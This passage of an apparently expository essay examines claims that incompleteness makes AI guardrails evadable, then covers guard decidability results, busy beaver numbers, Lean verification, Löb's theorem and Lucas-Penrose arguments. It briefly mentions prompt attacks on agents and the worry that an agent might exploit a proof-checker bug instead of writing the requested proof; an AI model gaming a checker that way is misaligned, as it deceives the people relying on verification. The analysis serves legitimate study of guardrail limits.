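For Theorem 2, Vassilev changes the program so that it tries only strings that the policy blocks. He argues that there are infinitely many of these, since adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy also blocks. A policy that banned only five exact prompts would be an exception. The rest of the argument stays the same. Given a fixed, sound checker and infinitely many blocked prompts, Theorem 2 is correct. Theorem 4 is Chaitin's theorem with "prompts" in place of "strings", and it is also correct.

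### From complexity to harmful prompts

Vassilev's proof concerns the statement "K(x) is greater than n", where K(x) is the complexity of a prompt x. A prompt's complexity has nothing to do with whether it is harmful, so the proof does not show that a guardrail would let a harmful prompt through. When he introduces his checkers, Vassilev gives a different example of a truth, that x is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable. His conclusion would follow if some harmful prompt could not be proved unacceptable, because a guardrail that blocked prompts only on proof would let it through.

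A one-sentence request for a cake recipe and a one-sentence request for help in building a weapon might each have 100 characters. At 8 bits per character, a program can quote either one in 800 bits, plus a little for the instruction to print. The statement "K(x) is greater than 100,000" is therefore almost certainly false of both, and a filter can tell them apart without any information about their complexity. Strings with very high complexity are long and have little pattern, such as pages of random characters.

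The proof also starts from prompts that the policy already blocks, because Vassilev defines the set that his program searches as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". If the checker cannot establish the complexity of some x in that set, the policy still blocks x. We could read the definition more generously, as the prompts that the policy ought to block, but the program would then need a procedure for listing all of them, which is a large part of what a perfect filter requires. The program could instead search all strings, as in Theorem 4, but then the proof would not involve harm.

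A filter that refuses every prompt shows that Theorem 2 does not imply that some prompt evades the guardrails. The filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it. Whatever checker we attach, some blocked prompts have high complexity that the checker cannot verify, but no prompt evades the filter.

Nobody would want such a filter, and a defender of the paper could reply that guardrails must also let acceptable prompts through. But a short program can also enforce, without error, a policy that blocks every prompt containing a word from a fixed list and permits all others. Theorem 2 holds for this policy too. The policy may serve its purpose poorly, because people can express harmful requests in other words, but Chaitin's theorem has no bearing on that problem.

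NIST's announcement relies on an analogy with Gödel, comparing a set of guardrails to a finite set of statements. In it, Vassilev says that no finite set of statements gives a theory that is both complete and consistent. However, some finite sets do. The toy system of odd numbers becomes complete and consistent with two axioms and two rules, while Peano arithmetic is incomplete even though it has infinitely many axioms. Vassilev also suggests that adding statements might remove contradictions, but it can only fill gaps in what a theory proves.

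An incomplete formal system can neither prove nor disprove some statements, but a filter must either block or pass every prompt. If the filter passes only prompts that a sound checker has verified as harmless, incompleteness may cause it to block some harmless prompts, but it won't let any harmful ones through.

### Systems with a maximum prompt length

Vassilev offers Theorems 3 and 5 for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. He is right that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. He also observes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. This does not show that any prompt escapes the rules, because one rule can cover any number of prompts.

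Theorems 3 and 5 fail because a finite set of truths always has a checker that verifies all of them. Each prompt x has one complexity, K(x), and "K(x) is greater than n" is true only for values of n below it. With finitely many prompts, there are finitely many such truths. A formal system can take all of them as axioms, so each has a one-line proof that a lookup table can check. Nobody knows how to fill in the table, but it is still a counterexample, because the theorems are supposed to hold for any checker.

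The error in the proof comes from letting n grow. The proof reaches a contradiction only if n is larger than the size of the search program. But once n reaches the largest complexity of any prompt in the set, the statement "K(x) is greater than n" is false for every prompt. Vassilev handles this case separately, noting that the checker never accepts the statement and counting the theorem as satisfied. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and here the statement is false.

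So n has to be at least as large as the search program and smaller than the complexity of the most complex prompt. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, and 8 bits per character, a context window of one million tokens holds 32 million bits. A program can always quote a prompt in full, so no prompt of this size has a complexity much above 32 million. (Quoting the tokens by number lowers this bound to about 17 million bits plus the size of the vocabulary list.) Writing the number 32,000,000 takes only 25 bits, so the contradiction can arise only if the rest of the search program, including the checker, has a description shorter than about 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes.

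Some checkers are that short. A checker for proofs in standard set theory probably has a limit below 100,000 bits, by the rough estimate given earlier. A string of 20,000 random characters fits easily into the window and almost certainly has a complexity above that limit, but set theory cannot prove that it does. So a short checker cannot verify some truths about prompts of limited length, as long as the set in question includes prompts of this kind.

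Many guardrails are much larger than the ceiling. A safety classifier with one billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 billion bits, 250 times the ceiling. The contradiction does not arise unless a program 250 times shorter can reproduce the classifier. Such a classifier also does not verify proofs, so it is not a checker in the theorem's sense.

A checker needs only about 4 megabytes of built-in data to escape the argument. Let N be the largest complexity of any prompt in the window, roughly 32 million bits. There are fewer than 2^(N+1) programs of up to N bits, so the number of them that eventually stop fits into N + 1 bits. A checker with this number built in could run all these programs side by side until that many had stopped. The remaining programs never stop, so the checker would have found the shortest program for every prompt in the window. Nobody knows the number, and the computation would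 take unimaginably long, but such a checker exists, and its search program is too long to produce a contradiction.

### What a theorem about guardrails needs

A proof about guardrails must account for the policy they enforce. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) do this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, without citing Vassilev. They define a guard that inspects a language model's outputs as exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

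If an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some text w is forbidden. We can try every prompt with every sequence of random choices until the model produces w, which must happen eventually, and then apply the guard to w. This procedure decides the policy. So if the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a table of exceptions could correct any finite number.

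A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, but a policy that forbids exactly the programs that would perform a certain harmful action is undecidable, by a version of Rice's theorem. Amer and colleagues have to show that a policy is undecidable before they can conclude that no exact guard exists for it. Vassilev's proof does not include a step showing that a policy is undecidable.

Their conclusion is also more modest than NIST's. They point out that a guard can block every forbidden output by blocking everything. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If outputs have a maximum length, some guard blocks exactly the forbidden ones, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can construct that guard for every length limit. The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate. For any probability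 distribution over outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a result that, like Chaitin's, depends on the length of the rules. A gatekeeper reads a program's code and approves the program only if it finds a machine-checkable certificate of safety. If the gatekeeper's rulebook is sound and n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the gatekeeper never approves. The proof uses a program that contains the rulebook, searches for a certificate of its own safety, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists. The program therefore never performs the action and is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it.

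This result is about harmful behaviour, unlike a statement about K(x). But it guarantees only that at least one safe program will not be approved, not that a harmful one will be. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical".

### The advice to keep testing

In its announcement, NIST advises red teams to search constantly for prompts that break the guardrails, developers to update the guardrails after each discovery, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not the proof works. Amer and colleagues also call for monitoring after deployment and the authority to revise or suspend a system. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, told Help Net Security in March 2026 that adversarial tests should run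 automatically whenever a model or its prompts change.

Experience with real systems is a better argument for this advice than Gödel's theorem. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which, he reports, prompt-based attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. His stated goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Whether updates achieve that depends on how many harmful prompts still work and how hard they are to find, and his theorems don't establish either. He acknowledges that the proof includes no recipe for attacks and no explicit guidance for defenders on what to change.

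### The claim about reasoning

Theorem 4 is the part of the paper that is both correct and relevant to reasoning. For every fixed, sound checker, there are truths that it will never verify. The argument does not involve learning, neural networks or language, so it applies equally to a proof checker on a 1980s home computer. Vassilev presents computation as his only assumption about AI, but applying the theorem to an AI system also requires assuming that the system accepts only what a single sound checker has verified, which ordinary language models do not do.

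Vassilev writes that AI systems are limited "so that there are truths they will never be able to prove". This is correct if it means that for every fixed checker, there is some truth it cannot prove. It does not follow that some truth is unprovable in every checker, because people can add such a truth as an axiom, as they can with Gödel's sentence G. An AI system that can adopt new axioms is therefore not limited to what its original checker can prove, although choosing true axioms is a separate problem.

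He adds that AI, including present systems, may still discover and prove scientific truths unknown to humanity. But he writes in his conclusion that AI will always be limited in its ability to prove "all science truths known to humanity". Chaitin's theorem does not support this claim. If mathematicians have proved something in a formal system, a checker for that system will accept their proof. Most of what scientists know about the physical world rests on observation and experiment, and has no formal proof for a checker to verify.

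The only truths that the proof shows a checker cannot confirm are statements that particular strings have high complexity. Mathematicians working in set theory face the same kind of limit. An AI system can still have excellent grounds for believing such a statement without a proof, as anyone does about the million coin tosses.

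## What does incompleteness put out of an AI's reach?

Few people need a proof that a particular string has high complexity, but incompleteness also affects some statements that mathematicians care about. Logicians call a statement independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

### Independent statements

The most famous example is Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Most mathematicians work from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, usually with the axiom of choice added (ZFC). Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that ZFC is consistent. So neither an AI system nor a person can settle the hypothesis from these axioms. Set theorists have proposed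 further axioms that settle it, some making it true and others false. They disagree about which to adopt, and some doubt that the question has an answer.

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement about finite sets that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, but that ordinary set theory can prove. It is a variation on Ramsey's theorem, which implies that if we colour every pair of numbers from 1 to some large enough number red or blue, there will be four numbers whose six pairs all have the same colour. For four numbers, 18 is large enough. Paris and Harrington added the requirement that the number of members in the set be at least as large as its smallest member, so {3, 8, 20} qualifies but {4, 8, 20} does not. Their statement is that a long enough range of numbers always contains a single-coloured set that meets this requirement, however large a set we want, however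 many colours we use, and whether we colour pairs, triples or larger groups. An AI system that used only Peano arithmetic would never find a proof of this, but one that used set theory could copy a proof from a textbook.

### Busy beaver numbers

Busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, give one way to measure how complicated a question has to be before the usual axioms fail to answer it. They are defined using Turing machines with n states (roughly, n rows in the table of rules) that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape of zeros. Some of these machines run forever. Among all those that stop, S(n) is the number of steps that the slowest one takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

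No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for these machines. To find out whether a machine with n states ever stops, we could run it for S(n) steps, and if it were still going, we would know that it never stops.

Some individual values of the Busy Beaver function can still be proved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that runs for this many steps in 1989, but nobody had shown that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. To do so, the collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote programs to identify families of machines that never halt, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these enters a loop only after more than 10^51 steps.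 The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checked the entire argument. In 1963 Radó had called even S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady, who settled S(4) twenty years later, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

S(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, because of a six-state machine called Antihydra. In effect, this machine starts with 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never stop. But nobody has proved that it never stops, and nobody knows whether this can be proved in set theory.

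If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(n) when n is large enough. A machine can search every possible proof in ZF and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states and dates from 21 October 2026. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(215). If it could, it could also prove the result of running the machine for that many steps, which is a finite calculation, and conclude that the machine never stops. The same is true of ZF with the axiom of choice.

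Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built their first machine in 2016, with 7,910 states. The record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when four improvements came in eleven days. ChatGPT contributed to two of them, and Claude helped write machine-checked proofs for three. The threshold lies between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20.

### Open problems that AI systems settled in 2026

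In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial transformation has a polynomial inverse, is false in three or more dimensions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with major consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models.

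These problems were difficult, but the answers followed from axioms that mathematicians already had. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Before November 2026, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was independent of set theory. The hypothesis has the same logical form as a claim that a program never stops, and Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. We now know this machine runs forever. It has more than three times as many states as the 215-state machine whose halting cannot be settled in ZF, so a machine's size is a poor guide to whether a proof exists. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can be encoded in a machine with only 25 states and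 remains open.

None of this gets around incompleteness. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that the Riemann hypothesis is unprovable, so a proof of it would not contradict the theorem. We also can't infer much from the solved problems about how many of the unsolved ones are independent, because a problem with no proof could not be among those solved. If a model proved the consistency of ZF from the axioms of ZF alone, it would have shown that ZF is inconsistent.

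### Lean and its axioms

The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a programming language for mathematics with a built-in checker called the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

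Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, another makes logically equivalent statements equal, and the third lets a user treat equivalent objects as the same object. These axioms and Lean's built-in rules determine what the checker can ever accept.

Lean's fixed rules and axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that a statement about numbers and sets of numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with an extra axiom. The axiom is that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore would not guarantee that one exists in ZFC, though number theory rarely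 needs such large sets.

Lean's extra strength also lets it prove some statements that ZF cannot, such as that the 215-state machine never stops. This follows from a result in Carneiro (2026). *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* gives a machine-checked proof in Lean's logic that ZF is consistent, using only the principle that every statement is either true or false. But BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that looks for a contradiction in a theory stronger than Lean's. If that theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, and Lean's standard axioms cannot prove that it does.

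A language model that works with Lean can add an axiom in one line, as easily as a person can, so Lean's standard axioms limit what the checker accepts but not what the model can propose. Sutherland's list of axioms matters because Lean does not test whether a new axiom is true. If a model declared "0 = 1" as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, and also a proof of its negation.

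Mathematicians judge a proposed axiom by its consequences and by how well it fits with the rest of mathematics. A model could do the same, with some risk of error. But no fixed algorithm that adds only true axioms would let the model prove every truth of arithmetic, however long it ran, because Gödel's first theorem would apply to the algorithm and the checker together.

### Can a checker prove itself correct?

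In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a falsehood. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

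The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic, so it had nothing to do with Gödel's theorems. But it raised the question of how far anyone can trust a checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls people wondering whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He had not seen an agent do this without being told to. He then supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a Lean checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

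As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), that proof assumes the consistency of the set theory in which it interprets Lean's logic. Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. If Lean could prove without it that a checker for Lean's full logic never accepts a falsehood, Lean would have proved its own consistency. The conditional proof is still valuable, because it rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself and leaves an assumption that most mathematicians already accept. (Bugs in the compiler remain possible, so Breitner's team also made a version in another programming language.)

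An unconditional proof of consistency would be less reassuring than it sounds, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. For practical confidence, the record of use is better evidence. Aaronson observed in November 2026 that mathematicians had not needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which included Lean code.

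### Löb's theorem

We might want a system to prove that whatever it proves is true, which is more than proving its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb showed exactly when this is possible. Let F be a formal system that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, and let P be any statement in its language.

**Löb's theorem.** If F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F proves P.

F can prove "if F proves P, then P" only if it already proves P. The argument uses Gödel's coding to construct a sentence L for which F proves "L if and only if (if F proves L, then P)".

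1. Assume that F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Suppose F had a proof of L. It would then also have a proof of "if F proves L, then P". Since F can check proofs by calculation, it would have a proof of "F proves L" too, and so a proof of P. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves P".
3. From steps 1 and 2, F proves "if F proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
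5. F can confirm by calculation that it proves L. With step 3, it proves P.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". Since F can disprove 0 = 1, the sentence "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "F does not prove 0 = 1", which expresses F's consistency. If F proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem.

### Agents that trust only proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. They called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

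Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe. It must decide whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses F. The program cannot check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor is useful for finding proofs that the program has not found. So it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe.

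The successor will open a valve only if F proves that opening the valve is safe. To approve this in advance, the program must prove in F "if F proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if F already proves that opening the valve is safe. The same holds for every other action, including the disastrous ones. A sound F proves no disastrous action safe, so the program cannot prove in F that every action F proves safe is safe, and it has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It has the same difficulty with its own future proofs.

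A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. ZFC proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true, so a program that used ZFC could approve a successor that used Peano arithmetic. But that successor could approve only a successor that used a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The obstacle arises only when proof is required. An engineer who replaces a plant's controller relies on tests, inspection and experience with similar equipment, and is confident but not certain that it will work. An ordinary language model doesn't limit itself to proved conclusions either, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from trusting its own reasoning or a later model's. The theorem also doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

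### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, develops a theory of a principled kind of self-trust that falls short of proof. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A logical inductor lacks this knowledge and assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while it is still working them out. For example, it might give a 10 percent chance that a distant digit of pi is a 7 until it has time to calculate the digit.

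The algorithm works like a betting market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for logical sentences, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Another program lists the theorems of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, and this gradually settles some of the bets. The traders are all the programs that can choose their bets reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

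If the market kept pricing each new theorem in an easily recognised series at 0.5, a trader could buy them all and make unlimited profit. The condition rules this out, so the prices must approach 1, often long before anyone has proved the theorems.

The same mechanism gives a logical inductor confidence in the axioms it uses. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor assigns a probability on day n to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n increases. The inductor can gain the same kind of confidence in a stronger theory such as ZFC. However, its probability for the full consistency statement, which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, as do its probabilities for all sentences that the axioms neither prove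 nor disprove.

A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), compares this with self-trust in deductive logic. A logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and trusts its later ones. For example, if it assumes that after much more computation it will give a sentence a probability above 90 percent, then on that assumption it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 percent.

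The theorem gives the inductor only limited precision about its later beliefs, because exact knowledge would lead to a contradiction. One example is the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be at most 90 percent". If the later probability is above 90 percent, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that knew its later probability exactly would have to give the sentence a probability of zero, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem avoids this by using a gradual cutoff near 90 percent instead of a sharp one.

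This answers the problem Löb's theorem raises for an idealised reasoner, but it has limited use in engineering. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the published algorithm is far too slow to run on interesting problems. The self-trust theorem also concerns an inductor's own later beliefs, so it does not by itself justify trust in a successor with a different design. A trained language model is not a logical inductor, and nothing in its construction stops a clever bettor from profiting at its expense forever.

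### Calibration

We can still test how far to trust a model's confidence in its own answers by comparing it with the model's results. A model is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 700 right. It is overconfident on questions of this kind, because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 20 from the expected 900. Gödel's second theorem does not apply here, because "I am usually right about questions like these" is a claim about frequency, not provability.

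Potash's tests, described earlier, measured whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. A model can pass those tests and still be badly calibrated. If it gives a 90 percent chance that a claim is true and a 10 percent chance that it is false, the two numbers agree even if such claims are true only half the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how much calibration can depend on training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was under 1 percentage point after its initial training on text. After further training to make it a better assistant, the gap was about 7 points. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the figures don't carry over to its successors or to harder questions, so a developer has to repeat the measurement for each new model and kind of task.

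## Can people solve problems that an AI provably cannot?

Some philosophers have concluded from Gödel's theorem that the human mind is not a machine. A consistent formal system F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G, but a person who follows Gödel's argument can apparently see that G is true. If no machine could match this, no AI system that runs on a computer could do everything a person can. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose gave the best-known versions of the argument. More recently, two computer scientists proved a narrower result about AI systems that never make a false claim.

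### Lucas's argument

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in five steps.

1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of a formal system.
2. A machine that modelled the mind would have to be consistent and produce truths of arithmetic, because minds can do this.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, the corresponding formal system cannot prove its sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
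4. A person standing outside the system can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the same argument works against any other machine.

Adding G as an axiom, or adding a rule that keeps adding such sentences forever, only produces another machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had dismissed beating one machine this way as a "petty triumph", because nobody could beat all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must propose a particular machine as a model of the mind, and he then finds something that machine cannot do.

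The first step of the argument fails for an ordinary language model, because the sentences it prints are not the theorems of a consistent system. But the argument also has a problem when the machine only proves theorems.

### Does a person know that G is true?

Gödel's proof establishes "if F is consistent, then G". F can prove this conditional too, so it gives people no advantage. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that F is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

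People have good reasons to believe that some systems are consistent. For example, set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a machine that uses set theory can give the same proof. A person who uses resources outside F has an advantage over F, but not over a machine with the same resources.

Lucas answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. He called human contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", since people withdraw one of the conflicting claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But an assumption we have to make can still be false, and Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until mathematicians found a contradiction in it. A program can also withdraw conflicting claims. Lucas held that a self-correcting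 machine would still have a Gödel sentence, but we would have to know that the machine's corrected claims are consistent to know that this sentence is true.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument a kind of "logical conjuring-trick". He offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while anyone else can see that it is true and say so. This doesn't show that Lucas has a weaker mind than other people, because each of them has a similar sentence with their own name in it. A Gödel sentence differs in that it is about numbers and doesn't mention a speaker, but it too is unprovable only in certain systems, and a different machine can prove it.

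### Not knowing which machine one is

In Lucas's game, the opponent has to specify the machine. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, examined how much the argument depends on this. Suppose a person can prove only truths, and let S contain everything the person can prove and whatever follows logically from it. Benacerraf derived a contradiction from three assumptions about a machine M:

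- The person can prove that M's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that all of M's theorems are in S.
- M can prove everything in S.

S contains only truths, so the person can prove that S is consistent. By the second assumption, the person can then prove that M is consistent, which can be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic by the first assumption. By the third assumption, M can prove that sentence too. M therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem M is inconsistent. All of M's theorems are in S, so S is also inconsistent, which contradicts the fact that S contains only truths.

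At least one of the assumptions must be false, but Gödel's theorems do not determine which. Lucas rejects the third, that a machine can prove everything a person can. Benacerraf pointed out that we could reject the second instead. A person might be a machine whose program is too complicated for them to find out which machine they are. Even if they were shown the program, they might be unable to prove that it produces only statements they could prove themselves.

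Lucas (2003) objected that mechanism loses all content if we don't know what kind of machine we are. But we can have evidence that something exists without being able to identify it, just as a detective can establish that somebody took the money without knowing who. People also often have a program without understanding what it will do. A language model's developers, for example, have all its weights but cannot prove that its claims are consistent.

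### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, defended a simple version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The simple version concerns claims that a particular program never stops.

1. Suppose mathematicians establish all such claims by one algorithm, and they can know that this algorithm is sound.
2. From its description, they can construct a program that never stops if the algorithm is sound, but the algorithm cannot establish that it never stops.
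3. Since they know that the algorithm is sound, they know that the program never stops.
4. So the algorithm does not include all their methods, which contradicts the first step.

Mathematicians therefore do not rely on a single algorithm that they can know to be sound. Penrose (1996) noted that none of the nine commentators he was answering had disputed this conclusion. However, mathematicians might still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one whose soundness they cannot establish. Penrose accepted that both were logically possible but found them implausible. He regarded mathematical errors as correctable departures from an ideal that people can recognise. He also doubted that evolution could have produced an algorithm that settles questions beyond standard set theory, since our ancestors' survival did not depend on such questions.

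Trained networks make the evolutionary argument less convincing. The models that found the new proofs of 2026 use methods that nobody wrote down and nobody can show to be sound. Their training included a lot of mathematics, but a mathematician's education does too, so evolution may only have had to produce a good general learner.

In his second argument, Penrose tries to avoid assuming that mathematicians can know which algorithm they use. He uses "I am F" as shorthand for "F contains every method of mathematical proof available to humans".

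1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from "I am F", and F′ ought to include everything I can derive in this way.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument more interesting than the first. As Penrose reports, he objected that the contradiction comes from believing that one's own reasoning is sound. The sentence "My methods do not establish this sentence" illustrates this. If my methods established it, it would be false, and they would be unsound. So if I know that my methods are sound, I know that they do not establish the sentence. But that is the sentence itself, so I have now established it, which is a contradiction that does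 not depend on assuming that anyone is a machine.

Penrose replied that soundness should cover only claims that a particular program never stops, which excludes the troublesome sentence. But the argument also requires reasoning about "I am F", which is not such a claim. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that Penrose's argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply even to statements about truth and provability. Such notions easily lead to paradoxes like the one above, so any version of the argument needs explicit rules for using them.

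### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself concluded only that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical questions that no human mind could ever settle. Suppose a machine could prove exactly the theorems that mathematicians could prove if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes. If those theorems are consistent and include basic arithmetic, then by Gödel's first theorem there is a sentence that the machine can neither prove nor disprove, and the mathematicians could not settle it either.

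Koellner recounts that Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Koellner also showed that it can be proved in a formal system with suitable rules for truth and provability. Lucas and Penrose wanted to establish the first alternative, a stronger claim. Gödel also recognised the possibility that Benacerraf later described. *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011) quotes Gödel's remark that people who could not understand their own minds might mistake this inability for boundlessness.

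The disjunction has little bearing on whether an AI system could match real mathematicians. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher David Boyer that any person's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas replied that the question was what a person could do, not what they happen to do. That is a fair defence, but it means his conclusion is about human potential, which no test can fully measure.

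### Can anyone model a mind?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate a different argument that machines cannot match human intelligence. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a person in a natural and social environment. One reason they give is that such systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that we cannot infer what will happen over time in a single history from an average over many possible histories.

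They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average is 1.05, so the expected gain is 5 percent per round. But one win and one loss multiply the player's wealth by 0.9. Over many rounds, wins and losses are about equally common, so almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero.

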